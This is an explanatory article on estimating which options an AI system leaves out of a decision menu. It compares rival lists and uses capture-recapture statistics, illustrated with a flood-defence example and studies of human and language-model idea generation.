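# Estimating which options an AI system left out by generating rival lists

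## What an excluded option is and how a second list can reveal it

AI systems now draw up many of the lists from which people choose, such as treatments for a patient, sites for a clinic, or measures against flooding. An excluded option is a course of action that should have been on such a list but isn't. No one considered it and rejected it. An exclusion is harder to catch than a bad recommendation because a careful reader can look for faults in the listed options, but nothing on the list shows what is missing.

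An auditor can estimate which options an AI system left out by getting a second list. The auditor puts the same question to another AI model, a panel of people or a search program, without showing them the AI system's list, and then compares the two. The AI system's list is called the menu, and the list made without seeing it is called a rival list. Most of the problems with this method predate AI.

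### Power over what never comes up

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argued that power also works by keeping matters from ever coming up for decision. Many students of American town politics in the early 1960s missed this because they measured power by watching who got their way when a town made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz called it nondecision-making and distinguished it from deciding to do nothing. For example, a council that votes down a flood wall has made a decision, which it hasn't if it never hears of the wall because everyone in town knows the subject is unwelcome.

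Bachrach and Baratz took their example from a study of a small town it called Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances but kept them to themselves, although nobody had ordered them to. They knew the town's rural values, its custom of settling everything by unanimous vote and the hold of nonprofessionals on the leading posts. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that the town's leaders could sustain this situation "even if indirectly and unconsciously".

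That remark matters for AI because the article contains two accounts of the idea, and only the later one fits a list that a machine wrote. In the opening account, people manipulate a community's values and procedures. The later account requires only that values, rules, power relations and force, alone or together, in fact prevent a grievance from becoming an issue.

Suppose a town engineer asks a chatbot for ways to protect the town from floods. The model gives the answers its training makes most likely, which may well be walls, pumps and drains. The word "protect" perhaps makes it even more likely to suggest these, and less likely to suggest moving the houses. It stops at six options because the engineer asked for six, or because lists tend to be about that long. The council then debates those six carefully but never considers buying out the lowest street. Nobody wanted to exclude that option,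 and the engineer would probably have been glad to hear of it.

Philosophers of AI have described the same effect. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, identifies shaping people's options as one of the main ways power is exercised over them through automated systems, and asks whether that power belongs to the system or to whoever controls it. An auditor can leave that question open, since the option is missing either way. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes work on human oversight because it tends to start after the options are fixed, when AI has already helped to settle which futures seem realistic and which are no longer considered. Ji makes a conceptual argument and does not estimate how much is excluded this way.

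An auditor can find an option that an AI system left out by reading a rival list, even though the system's own list doesn't show what is missing. Bachrach and Baratz made a similar argument about nondecisions. They accepted the old objection that a nondecision is a nonevent and so can't be observed, but answered that a researcher can still observe the latent issue and the pressures that suppress it.

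### Why the person choosing does not notice

The evidence suggests that people who read a menu mostly can't tell when an option is missing, which makes all this matter more.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the classic experiment in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) presents its figures. The experiment used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, in this case the ways a car can fail to start. One group of college students saw the full tree, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw trees that were missing three of the six named branches. Everyone then estimated how many of every hundred failures belonged under each heading. The researchers told them in the instructions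 that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

The 93 people with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and another 39% under starting system, ignition and mischief. The 29 people whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "other", but they put 14%. The 26 people whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches should have put 61% there, but they put 23%. In a second study, people with pruned trees also judged a failure to start less likely overall.

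Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, put 21.5% under "other" where 44.1% belonged. Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better. Of the weight that belonged to the missing branches, the mechanics moved about 41% to "other", against 16% for the students with the same tree, though only 16 mechanics had the pruned tree and 13 the full one. Similarly, in a later experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the bias. Their results point mainly to availability, meaning that people give weight to what comes easily to mind, but ambiguity about what the categories cover added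 to the effect.

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested whether people do better when they start from a blank page and their own wishes. The participants, who were business students, listed objectives (what a person wants out of a decision) rather than options, so the parallel with a menu is close but not exact. They first listed every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school. They then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of these matched something on their own list.

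The 62 students with usable answers ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and missed 7.6, and 71% of the students had missed at least one of their own top five. In a second study, 63 executive students ranked their top objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. Of these students, 35% had missed their most important objective. A third study gave students a week, with a reminder halfway, to think about a decision they were facing, the choice of a summer internship. The 28 who finished still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives that they later called relevant. They rated the missed ones 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for those they had listed. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct evidence that these omissions led to worse choices.

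Neither experiment involved an AI system. A closer case is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), in which ten marketing and sales professionals reviewed a language model's plain-English answers to eight data-analysis tasks. The researchers asked them to identify every shortcoming, including omitted steps. A note with each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus worth 75% of the base pay. The participants flagged explicit errors more often than missing elements. When the model had to propose new variables for predicting sales, no participant named a variable that it should have added. When it searched for the best marketing plan only within the range of past spending, no one objected, although spending more than before is an ordinary idea.

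Virk and Liu suspected that users accept an AI's choices without question because they struggle to imagine others. To test this, they gave 18 more professionals a version with clearly separated steps, and for half the tasks they added two alternatives to each step. The results were mixed. With alternatives, participants found the most flaws in four of the eight tasks, by a large margin, but in three others they did better without them. In one of those three, the model had tested a single price when the task called for a range, and eight of nine readers caught this in the plain version, compared with four of nine in the version with alternatives. These results don't confirm the suspicion, and the samples are small. The language model is now old, but the survey tested the readers rather than the model.

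A sharper warning may help more. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, after being directly challenged to do better and warned that important ones were missing. Category names also helped, while sample objectives helped less. Such a warning takes little effort and is worth adding to any menu, but a person can honestly give it only if they know the menu has gaps.

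### The audit in five steps

An auditor who wants to know what a menu left out can proceed as follows.

1. Fix the question. Everyone who draws up a list gets the same wording, the same facts and the same limits of money, law and time. Otherwise the lists differ because the questions did. Any limit on length belongs here too, since a model with orders to give six options cannot cover a field of ten.

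2. Collect the rival lists blind. The fault-tree results are the reason. People who have seen a partial list give too little weight to whatever it lacks, and a panel that has read the menu will probably produce variations on it. It also helps if the list-makers differ from one another, because similar AI models may overlook the same things.

3. Apply a matching rule, the test that decides whether two differently worded options count as one. It should be in writing before anyone compares the lists. Bond and colleagues let their students do the matching and thought them too generous: one student matched an enjoyable environment to making good networking contacts. Loose matches of this sort make a list look more complete than it is.

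4. Screen for validity. Judges strike out options that are unfeasible or beside the point. They should not know which list an option came from, and they should screen the menu's options along with the rest. Bond and colleagues slipped a bogus objective into their third study to see whether people were paying attention (it scored 2.9 out of 9), and an auditor can plant a bad option for the same purpose.

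5. Compute coverage and novelty.

Both measures are fractions. To calculate coverage, the auditor scores the menu against a reference set of options. This is often the pooled list, which contains every distinct option from the menu and the rival lists.

coverage = options in the reference set that the menu contains ÷ all options in the reference set

novelty = options on a list that match nothing on the lists it is compared with ÷ all options on that list

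### A worked example

This example uses the flooding town again, with invented lists. The AI system offers a menu of six options. A second model offers eight, four of which are on the menu. A human panel offers seven, two of which are on the menu and three of which are on the second model's list. One option appears on all three lists.

| Option | Menu | Second model | Human panel | Workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
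| Raise the levees | x | x | x | yes |
| Build a flood wall along the main street | x | x | | yes |
| Widen the storm drains | x | x | | yes |
| Add a pumping station | x | x | | yes |
| Set up a flood-warning system | x | | x | yes |
| Fit removable barriers at the bridge | x | | | yes |
| Restore the wetlands upstream | | x | x | yes |
| Buy out the houses on the lowest street | | x | x | yes |
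| Dig a diversion tunnel through the hill | | x | | no |
| Put the existing houses on floats | | x | | no |
| Pay farmers upstream to let their fields flood | | | x | yes |
| Move the electrical substation to higher ground | | | x | yes |
| Dam the river in the next county | | | x | no |

The three lists have 21 entries between them. Subtracting the pairwise overlaps (4, 2 and 3) leaves 12, but this completely removes the one option common to all three lists. Adding it back gives a pooled list of 13 options. The menu contains six of them, so its coverage is 6/13, or 46%, and seven are missing. Screening removes three of those seven as unworkable, which leaves four real omissions in a pool of ten and raises coverage to 60%.

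Screening also lowers novelty, the share of options not on the menu, because an unscreened count includes odd ideas whether they are good or bad. The second model's novelty falls from 50% (4 of 8) to 33% (2 of 6) when only workable options are counted. The panel's falls from 71% (5 of 7) to 67% (4 of 6).

These percentages depend on the matching rule and the reference set. If a looser rule treats the wetlands and the farmers' fields as one option, "hold the water upstream", the pool shrinks to nine and coverage rises to 67%. If the rule instead merges the levees with the flood wall, the menu shrinks to five options and coverage falls to 56%. Using the pooled list as the reference set also raises the menu's coverage slightly, because the pool includes the barriers at the bridge, which only the menu proposed. The menu covers five of the rivals' nine workable options, again 56%. An auditor should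 report the reference set and the matching rule with any coverage figure.

The percentage also doesn't show what kind of option is missing, so the council needs to see the four omitted options as well as the 60%. Five of the six options on the menu keep the water out or carry it off, and the sixth warns people that it is coming. The four omitted options each give the water somewhere to go or move something out of its way.

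### The options on nobody's list

The larger weakness is that the pool is not the whole space of options. If the town had 20 workable options, the menu would cover 30% of them, and the three lists would not show this. If the matching and screening are sound, the menu's coverage of the whole space can't be higher than its coverage of the pool. Another rival list can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. With only the second model's list, the auditor would have reported 75% after screening, and the panel's list lowered that to 60%. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlaps between lists to estimate how many options are missing from all of them, but only by making assumptions about how people and models came up with the options.

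Philosophers of science have described a similar problem. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Bas van Fraassen pointed out in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that this comparison covers only the theories someone has thought of, so the winner may be merely the best of a bad lot. To believe the winner, a scientist must also believe that the truth is probably somewhere in the lot, and the comparison gives no grounds for that. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well and that later scientists came to accept. If so, today's scientists are probably missing such theories too.

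This problem only partly applies to a menu of options. At most one theory of heredity is true, while a town may have several good ways to protect itself from flooding, and a council that picks one of them has lost little by not hearing of the others. But the council can know that its choice is good without knowing that it is the best available, and a menu with gaps can lead it to mistake a good option for the best one.

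Peter Lipton gave a well-known reply to van Fraassen's bad-lot argument in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993). The argument grants that scientists are good at ranking theories and denies only that they have reason to expect the truth to be among the theories they rank. Lipton answered that scientists need mostly correct background beliefs to rank theories well, and that those beliefs were once candidates on somebody's list. Scientists who rank reliably must therefore have been drawing up decent lists for some time.

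The experiments found a wide gap between judging ideas and producing them. Bond and colleagues' students recognized relevant objectives when they saw them, but had failed to think of half of them. Similarly, a panel that can tell a sound flood scheme from a foolish one may still leave sound schemes off its menu, although its knowledge ought to help it think of them.

Lipton's reply probably works better for a group than for any one list-maker. Bond and colleagues also describe how one of them, Ralph Keeney, interviewed 12 executives about the aims of a new software company that the disc-drive maker Seagate was assembling. Together the executives named 39 distinct objectives. Individuals named between 8 and 23, with an average of 36% of the combined list. When shown that list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. Their agreement is weak evidence that the list was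 complete, since the people who saw half a fault tree did not find much missing either.

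## Business ideas: estimating how many options no one has listed

The Seagate managers who approved their combined list of objectives had nothing to check it against. The overlap between the objectives they named in separate interviews would have been better evidence of whether the list was complete than their approval was. The less often people working separately name the same items, the more items probably remain unnamed. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate how many items exist, including those nobody has found.

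The method comes from counting animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. They point out that it suits any search by two or more people for a finite number of items. They came to it through literature reviews, where two readers go through the same references and each overlooks some relevant papers.

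### Two lists and their overlap

The simplest version needs only two lists:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of items on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in the next catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. In the flood example, four of the second model's eight options are also on the menu, so the menu probably has about half of all the options. The menu has six options, so N is 6 × 8 ÷ 4, or 12. An auditor who has already calculated the rival list's novelty can subtract it from 100% to estimate the menu's coverage.

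But 12 must be too low, because the three lists together already contain 13 options. The menu and the human panel's list share only two options, which gives an estimate of 6 × 7 ÷ 2, or 21. Both calculations use the same menu, but the estimate nearly doubles when people write the rival list.

The AI models' shared habits would explain the gap. Both AI lists have the levees, the flood wall, the drains and the pumps, and neither has the farmers' fields or the substation. The formula gives a low estimate of what is left to find when two lists overlap heavily, but the overlap may only mean that both models tend to produce the same options first. The estimate is therefore too low when the lists miss the same things. Screening out the unworkable options doesn't fix the problem. The two estimates become 9 and 18, and the lower one is less than the ten workable options already on the lists.

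With lists this short, chance could produce the gap too. Webster and Kemp object that the simple formula doesn't show how accurate its estimate is, and that it fails at the extremes. It gives an infinite total when two lists share nothing, and no omissions when one list contains the whole of the other. For searches in which both sides try to find everything, they estimate the number that both missed as (n1 − m + 1)(n2 − m + 1) ÷ m, and they give a standard deviation for it. This puts the total at about 14 for the menu and the second model, give or take 4, and at 26 for the menu and the panel, give or take 20. Even these figures are rough, since they assume that the searchers found many items. If each list-maker instead stops at a preset number, as a model does when the engineer asks for six options, Webster and Kemp's average is finite only when the lists share at least three items, and the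 menu and the panel share two.

### Why the estimate usually errs low

The two-list formula assumes that every item is equally easy to find and that finding it on one list doesn't make it more likely to appear on the other. When the first assumption fails, the second can fail too, even if the list-makers never communicate. Suppose a town has 20 options. Ten are obvious, and any list-maker has an 80% chance of thinking of each. Ten are obscure, with a 10% chance each. Two people working independently will each name nine options on average and share about 6.5 of them, nearly all obvious. The formula then gives 9 × 9 ÷ 6.5, or about 12, although there are 20 options.

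This problem is well known in epidemiology. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French disease surveillance, describes studies that compare the national hospital database with registers of notified cases. The doctors who code diagnoses for the hospital database are often also responsible for notifying the registers, so a case they miss is likely to be missing from both. According to the review, these studies are therefore likely to undercount cases. It recommends using at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether the other two depend on each other. The flood auditor has a third list, but it provides only seven options on which to compare the other two.

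More lists don't remove the need for an assumption. With three lists, an option can be present or absent in eight combinations. The auditor can count the options in seven of these, but has to estimate how many are absent from all three lists. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows that the data alone don't determine this number. Assuming that the lists are independent gives a single estimate, but that assumption is often unjustified. A weaker assumption, such as a limit on how strongly the lists depend on each other, gives a range.

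The auditor can at least try several assumptions and report the estimate under each. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does this for casualty counts, where lists from different human-rights organizations tend to contain the same victims. The estimate barely changed when the lists were slightly dependent but rose substantially when the dependence was stronger. If shared habits doubled the overlap between the two AI flood lists from two options to four, the estimate should be 24 instead of 12.

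Matching errors can instead raise the estimate. If the panel wrote "strengthen the river banks" and the auditor doesn't match it to "raise the levees", the overlap between the menu and the panel drops from two to one and the estimate jumps from 21 to 42. This is a real risk with written descriptions. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, applied capture-recapture to three collections of short phrases for causes and effects, such as "virus" and "sickness". They estimated that the collections contain 5.8% of about 293,000 existing causes and effects. But they counted two phrases as the same only when a computed similarity score exceeded 0.95, and the collections differ in style. One is full of proper nouns and chemical names, and another tends to use longer phrases. Some of the low overlap may therefore reflect wording and subject matter, which would make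 293,000 too high.

### 1,368 ideas from students

The largest test on human ideas is *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2011). Kornish and Ulrich wanted to know whether companies waste money when many people look for ideas separately, since those people may keep finding the same ones. They collected 1,368 ideas from students in their courses on innovation and product development. About half the students were mid-career professionals. The students worked alone and usually gave five ideas each, describing each idea with a title and a short paragraph. One idea was a service that would seat single people together on planes.

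The hardest part was deciding which ideas were the same. Comparing every pair would have taken about 200,000 judgments, or 2,500 hours of work with three raters per pair. Kornish and Ulrich instead gave 230 student raters lists of 68 to 85 ideas and asked each rater to group the similar ideas, then the identical or essentially identical ones. They arranged the lists so that each pair of ideas appeared together about four times on average. They counted two ideas as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had said so, and also tried a threshold of 50%.

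Two ideas that were each judged identical to a third were not always identical to each other. At the looser threshold, a chain of pairs that counted as identical linked a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. Kornish and Ulrich therefore merged ideas only when every pair in the group counted as identical. They also threw out unusually large groups, after one rater declared 49 ideas essentially the same.

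Their model starts from T possible ideas, each equally likely to come up every time someone has an idea. After n ideas, any given one is still unused with a probability of about e^(−n/T), so this is also the chance that the next idea will be new. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of distinct ideas:

u(n) = (1/a)(1 − e^(−an)), where T = 1/a

Kornish and Ulrich knew n and u for each data set and solved for a. Ordinary algebra can't isolate a, but trial and error soon finds it. Suppose a group produces 100 ideas, of which 90 are distinct. The formula predicts 88.5 distinct ideas if T is 400 and 90.6 if T is 500. It predicts 90 if T is about 466. So a group with only ten repeats in 100 ideas has found less than a fifth of the ideas open to it.

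The estimate is sensitive to those few repeats. With 95 distinct ideas instead of 90, T is 966, and with 85 it is 299.

The table shows Kornish and Ulrich's results at the 70% threshold. The last column gives the total when they allowed some ideas to be more likely than others.

| Data set | Ideas | Distinct ideas | Estimated total | 95% interval | Total with unequal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
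| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 1,205–3,704 | 2,268 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 1,493–4,762 | 2,839 |
| New products for students, 2008 | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 1,333–3,333 | 2,334 |
| New products for students, 2009 | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 1,299–3,226 | 2,205 |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 806–1,493 | 1,192 |

The estimated total is about 1,000 ideas for the narrowest brief, new technologies for university classrooms, and more than 2,000 for the broader ones. Even for the narrowest brief, the students had come up with only a quarter of the estimated total.

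Dropping the assumption of equal chances raised every estimate by 4% to 10%. Kornish and Ulrich took the pattern of repeats in each data set, scaled it to different totals, and simulated the draws until the number of distinct ideas matched the actual number. The true effect is probably larger, because the pattern comes only from ideas that someone had. Most of those came up once, so the simulation can't distinguish a fairly rare idea from one that only one person in ten thousand would think of.

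The matching rule makes a much bigger difference. Kornish and Ulrich report estimated totals only for the stricter threshold, but they also give the number of distinct ideas at the looser one. With those counts, the same formula gives about 400 ideas for classroom technologies instead of 1,103, and about 1,000 for the 2008 student products instead of 2,115. In all five data sets, the result falls below the published 95% interval. The interval accounts for chance in which ideas turned up, but not for uncertainty about which ideas are the same.

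How broadly one defines an option matters for the same reason. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas into clusters that served a shared need. The classroom ideas fell into 99 of an estimated 116 clusters, and into 62 of 69 when the categories were broader still. A set of ideas can thus include most kinds of solution while missing three-quarters of the individual solutions. The kinds probably matter more to a town council. A list with no option for moving anything out of the water's way has a worse gap than one that includes only two of the five possible designs for a flood wall.

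These totals also depend on who was asked. Kornish and Ulrich define T as the number of distinct ideas that an unlimited supply of comparable people would eventually produce. If schoolchildren and surgeons were each asked for surgical instrument ideas, the two groups would have different totals, and neither would equal the number of possible instruments.

### The same method with a language model

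Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, applied the formula to GPT-4, then a leading language model. They asked it for much the same thing as two of the student groups, physical products for college students priced under $50. This time software did the matching. It turned each idea into a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between each pair of lists, which is close to 1 for texts with very similar content. Pairs that scored 0.8 or more counted as the same idea. Two clothing repair kits scored 0.82 and counted as one idea, while a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion scored 0.74 and counted as two.

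GPT-4 produced about 1,200 ideas in each session, and Meincke and colleagues averaged the results of five sessions. With a plain request, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, which implied an estimated total of about 3,700 distinct ideas. When the model was asked to list short titles first, then make them bolder and more different, and then write descriptions, repeats fell to 11.7% and the estimate rose to about 4,700. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these numbers are of historical interest only.

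GPT-4's estimated total was about twice the students' totals of a little over 2,000, but other results in the same paper suggest that it did not have access to twice as many product ideas. Ideas from a group of students were less alike, with an average similarity of 0.243, against 0.377 for GPT-4 with a plain request and 0.255 with the stepwise one. The totals also rest on different matching rules. Kornish and Ulrich's formula assumes that nobody sees the earlier ideas, but GPT-4 had all of its earlier ideas in view, and the stepwise request told it that no two should be the same. Both conditions help it avoid repeats, which makes the estimated total too high.

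The assumption of equal chances looks doubtful as well. In a separate sample of about 1,200 ideas, drawn from many sessions with different requests, Meincke and colleagues found a collapsible laundry hamper 30 times. If 3,700 ideas had been equally likely, each should have appeared less than once on average.

Meincke and colleagues warn that the method can estimate only how many ideas a particular technique could find, not how many exist. This limit matters in an audit. An engineer could ask the same chatbot for flood options a hundred times, see almost nothing new in the last fifty answers, and conclude that the list was complete. But those answers would show only that this model, given this request, would produce few new options, and the list might still omit one such as buying out the lowest street.

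### A lower bound from the rarest items

With three or more lists, the auditor can use the number of options that appear once or twice. If many options appear on only one list, there are probably others that just failed to appear on any. The statistician Anne Chao turned this into a formula for the smallest number of unseen items that the counts support:

unseen items ≥ f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

Here f1 is the number of items seen once and f2 the number seen twice. On the flood lists, six options appear on one list, six appear on two, and one appears on all three. The lower bound on unlisted options is 36 ÷ 12, or 3. Adding these to the 13 listed options gives at least 16, so the menu covers at most 6/16, or 38%, of all options, compared with 46% of the pooled list.

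Suppose the number of times each option appears follows a Poisson distribution with its own mean, λ. The chances that it appears zero, one and two times are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these over all the options gives the expected values of f0, f1 and f2, where f0 is the number of options never seen. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f1² ≤ f0 × 2f2, however much λ varies between options. Dividing by 2f2 gives the bound, f0 ≥ f1²/(2f2). It is exact when all options are equally easy to think of, and the true number is higher when they aren't.

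This is an advantage over the two-list formula, because the result is still a valid lower bound when some options are easier to think of than others. But the lower-bound formula assumes that no list was written to avoid the options on another. If an auditor tells each rival model to suggest something the others won't, more options will appear only once and the "lower bound" may be too high.

Bad options can inflate it too. The three unworkable flood options each appeared on only one list. Without them, f1 falls to 3, and the bound drops from 3 unseen options to 0.75. Bad options should therefore be screened out before the estimate, because otherwise they count as evidence that good ones are missing.

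A lower bound can also be far below the truth. *The Rest is Silence* (Moss, Hajič and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to estimate how many composers are missing from an international catalog of musical sources. The catalog lists 48,524 composers and the lower bound for the total is 78,432, so the catalog has at most 62% of them. With data from only the ten institutions with the largest holdings, the bound was 32,989, well below the number already in the full catalog. The smaller libraries hold works by composers that the large ones lack, and there is little sign of this in the large libraries' records. Ten lists from ten similar AI models could likewise give an auditor a bound that is far too low.

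A related statistic, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next item will be new. It is f1 ÷ n, where n is the number of entries on all the lists. The flood lists have 21 entries, so the chance that one more entry of the same sort would be new is about 6/21, or 29%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the statistic to estimate how many different meanings a language model's answers to a question could have, and notes that the resulting total is undefined when every answer in the sample is distinct. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how many different answers a model could give to an open-ended request, warns that the Good–Turing estimate varies a lot from sample to sample. An estimate based on a few short lists is therefore unreliable.

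### How much the missing items are worth

It is more useful for a council to know how much better its best plan could be if the list were complete than to know how many options are missing. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this kind of question in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They studied short instructions rather than menus. Each instruction, such as "no filler words", improves a language model's work when someone adds it to a prompt.

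They began by collecting such pieces in several ways, including asking a model for suggestions and taking apart the prompts that an automatic optimizer had written. From the number of pieces that turned up once and twice, they estimated how many existed, with a version of Chao's formula that suits small counts:

unseen items ≥ f1 × (f1 − 1) ÷ (2 × (f2 + 1))

On the unscreened flood lists, this version gives about 2 unseen options instead of 3. Spangher and colleagues then added the pieces to a prompt, starting with those that had helped most on their own, and recorded the model's score as the prompt grew. The score rose quickly at first and then leveled off. They fitted a curve to these scores and extended it from the number of pieces they had found to the number they estimated to exist. The further rise was their estimate of how much the missing pieces would add to the score.

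The curve predicted well over short distances. When Spangher and colleagues fitted it to the early part of a record and compared it with the rest, the typical error four to eight pieces ahead was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested the assumptions behind the method, and those results were less encouraging.

Estimates of the number of missing pieces depended heavily on which model made the suggestions. On one benchmark, a small open model's suggestions implied a total of 337, and a frontier model's implied 1,061. Chance also affected the estimates. The figure of 337 came from three collection runs combined, and leaving out one run at a time gave totals from 159 to 498. The rule for matching pieces mattered too. Merging only pieces with very similar wording made almost every piece look new and the supply seem endless, but a looser rule applied to the same pieces gave totals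 in the hundreds.

The shape of the curve caused a different problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the original fit put the best achievable score at 0.480, although one prompt had already scored 0.633. Spangher and colleagues then required this ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far. With that rule, the ceiling equaled the best score so far on five of the six benchmarks, so the method assigned zero value to all the missing pieces there. They acknowledge that this result follows from how the method is constructed.

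The method also assumes that missing pieces are worth no more together than separately, so it would undervalue pieces that helped only in combination. This assumption held up better, since in every prompt checked, the pieces together added no more than the sum of what each added alone. The same may not be true of a town's flood options, since a pumping station can be worth little without a wall to pump the water over.

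The main obstacle to using the method on menus is that a smooth curve can't predict outliers. Spangher and colleagues accept that an unseen piece could have an unpredictably large effect. They tried to estimate how large from the best pieces they had found, but failed. A council is worse off because it has a dozen options instead of a hundred, and one missing option could be worth more than everything on the menu.

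### Whether rare options are better

Leaving out options that few people think of matters less if those options are usually poor. Kornish and Ulrich tested whether student ideas with many similar neighbors were rated higher or lower than isolated ones, using ratings on a ten-point scale from 10 to 20 classmates per idea. Ideas with more neighbors scored higher in five of ten tests, though one of the five results was weak. Isolated ideas did not score significantly higher in any of the tests.

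The effect was small, with ratings rising by at most 0.064 points for each additional neighbor. The raters were also in the same classes as the people who had the ideas, so a need that many of them felt would have produced both more ideas and higher ratings. Finally, the test concerned only averages, and rare ideas could be slightly worse on average and still include the best one.

Spangher and colleagues found the opposite for instructions. On four of five benchmarks, pieces that had turned up only once helped more than those that had turned up three or more times. On a question-answering benchmark, the average gains were 0.027 and 0.004, respectively. Perhaps the most common advice was already in the starting prompt, so repeating it added little. Similarly, if a menu already has the obvious options, another obvious one may add less than an unusual one, even if the unusual one is no better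 by itself.

The evidence is too thin, and comes from settings too different, to support a general rule. An auditor shouldn't favor or discount an option because only one list-maker thought of it. Paying farmers to let their fields flood and moving the substation each appear on only one list, and the council would have to cost both to find out whether they are any good.

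## Sixteen models, one clinical case: whether different AI models make independent lists

The two AI lists in the flood example overlapped heavily, perhaps because the models share tendencies. The value of any audit that uses one model to check another depends partly on how common such shared tendencies are.

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models differ in their accounts of a psychotherapy client's problems. Therapists call such an account a formulation. A case can have several good formulations, and competent therapists of different schools can give quite different ones. The researchers registered their hypothesis and analysis plan in July 2026, before generating any data.

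A psychotherapist on the team wrote 15 short descriptions of invented clients, with problems such as depression or trauma but no diagnosis. The researchers gave them to 16 models from ten families, each family being one company's models. Answering as an experienced clinical supervisor, each model picked one of ten listed schools of therapy, or a combination, and wrote a formulation of 600 to 800 words in Spanish from that point of view, without access to the other models' texts. Each model did this 30 times per client, with the schools listed in varying order. After discarding garbled answers, the researchers had 7,082 formulations.

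On average, the 16 models' formulations of a client were as diverse as 1.69 completely unrelated texts. Sixteen formulations by a single model scored 1.43, so using 16 models instead of one raised the score by only 0.26.

### How sixteen texts can count as fewer than two

These scores are effective numbers. An effective number is how many fully distinct items would be as diverse as a collection of partly similar ones. Vega-Barbas and colleagues used one called the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022. Software computes the cosine similarity of every pair of texts, as Meincke and colleagues did with product ideas. The similarities go into a square table with one row and one column per text. The next step is to divide the table by the number of texts and find its eigenvalues, λ. The score is then:

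Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The eigenvalues add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the collection that lies in one independent direction. Identical texts all lie in the same direction, so one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If n texts have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2, which reflects what the texts share, and (1 − s)/2, which reflects how they differ. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1:

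−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

exp(0.325) ≈ 1.38

The two texts therefore count as 1.38. Adding an exact copy of one of them lowers the score slightly, to 1.35, whereas a simple count would rise from two to three, so the score suits a panel in which some models may be near-copies of others.

The formulations in the study had an average similarity of about 0.90, and the score stayed between 1.52 and 1.91 in all 450 runs. The true gap between the panel and a single model is probably somewhat larger than the reported 0.26, because the single model's texts came from runs that presented the ten schools in different orders, which made them more varied. All 16 models in a run saw the schools in the same order.

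Two features of the experiment may have made the texts more alike. The temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was only 0.4. The models also had to start from the same closed list of schools. The researchers checked the effect of the shared list and found it was small. The average score was 1.70 in the quarter of runs where the models agreed least about the school, and 1.64 in the quarter where they agreed most.

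That small difference also raises a doubt about the score. Therapists from different schools may well treat the same client differently, and an auditor would count their approaches as separate options. Yet the score hardly changes, perhaps because all the texts discuss the same client in the same format. The choice of school is closer to an option an auditor would list, and the models converged there too. For 13 of the 15 clients, about 69% of the models in a run picked the same school, on average.

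The score was also no higher for the seven clients whom the psychotherapist had designed to allow several readings. They averaged 1.675, compared with 1.695 for six of the others. Either the score doesn't detect this kind of openness, or these clients were less open to interpretation than the psychotherapist intended. Four outside therapists reviewed the descriptions, but the researchers didn't ask them about openness, and the therapists barely agreed on what they did rate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, their agreement was 0.03 on whether the descriptions were plausible and −0.13 on whether they gave enough information.

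### Why the most divergent model changes with the panel

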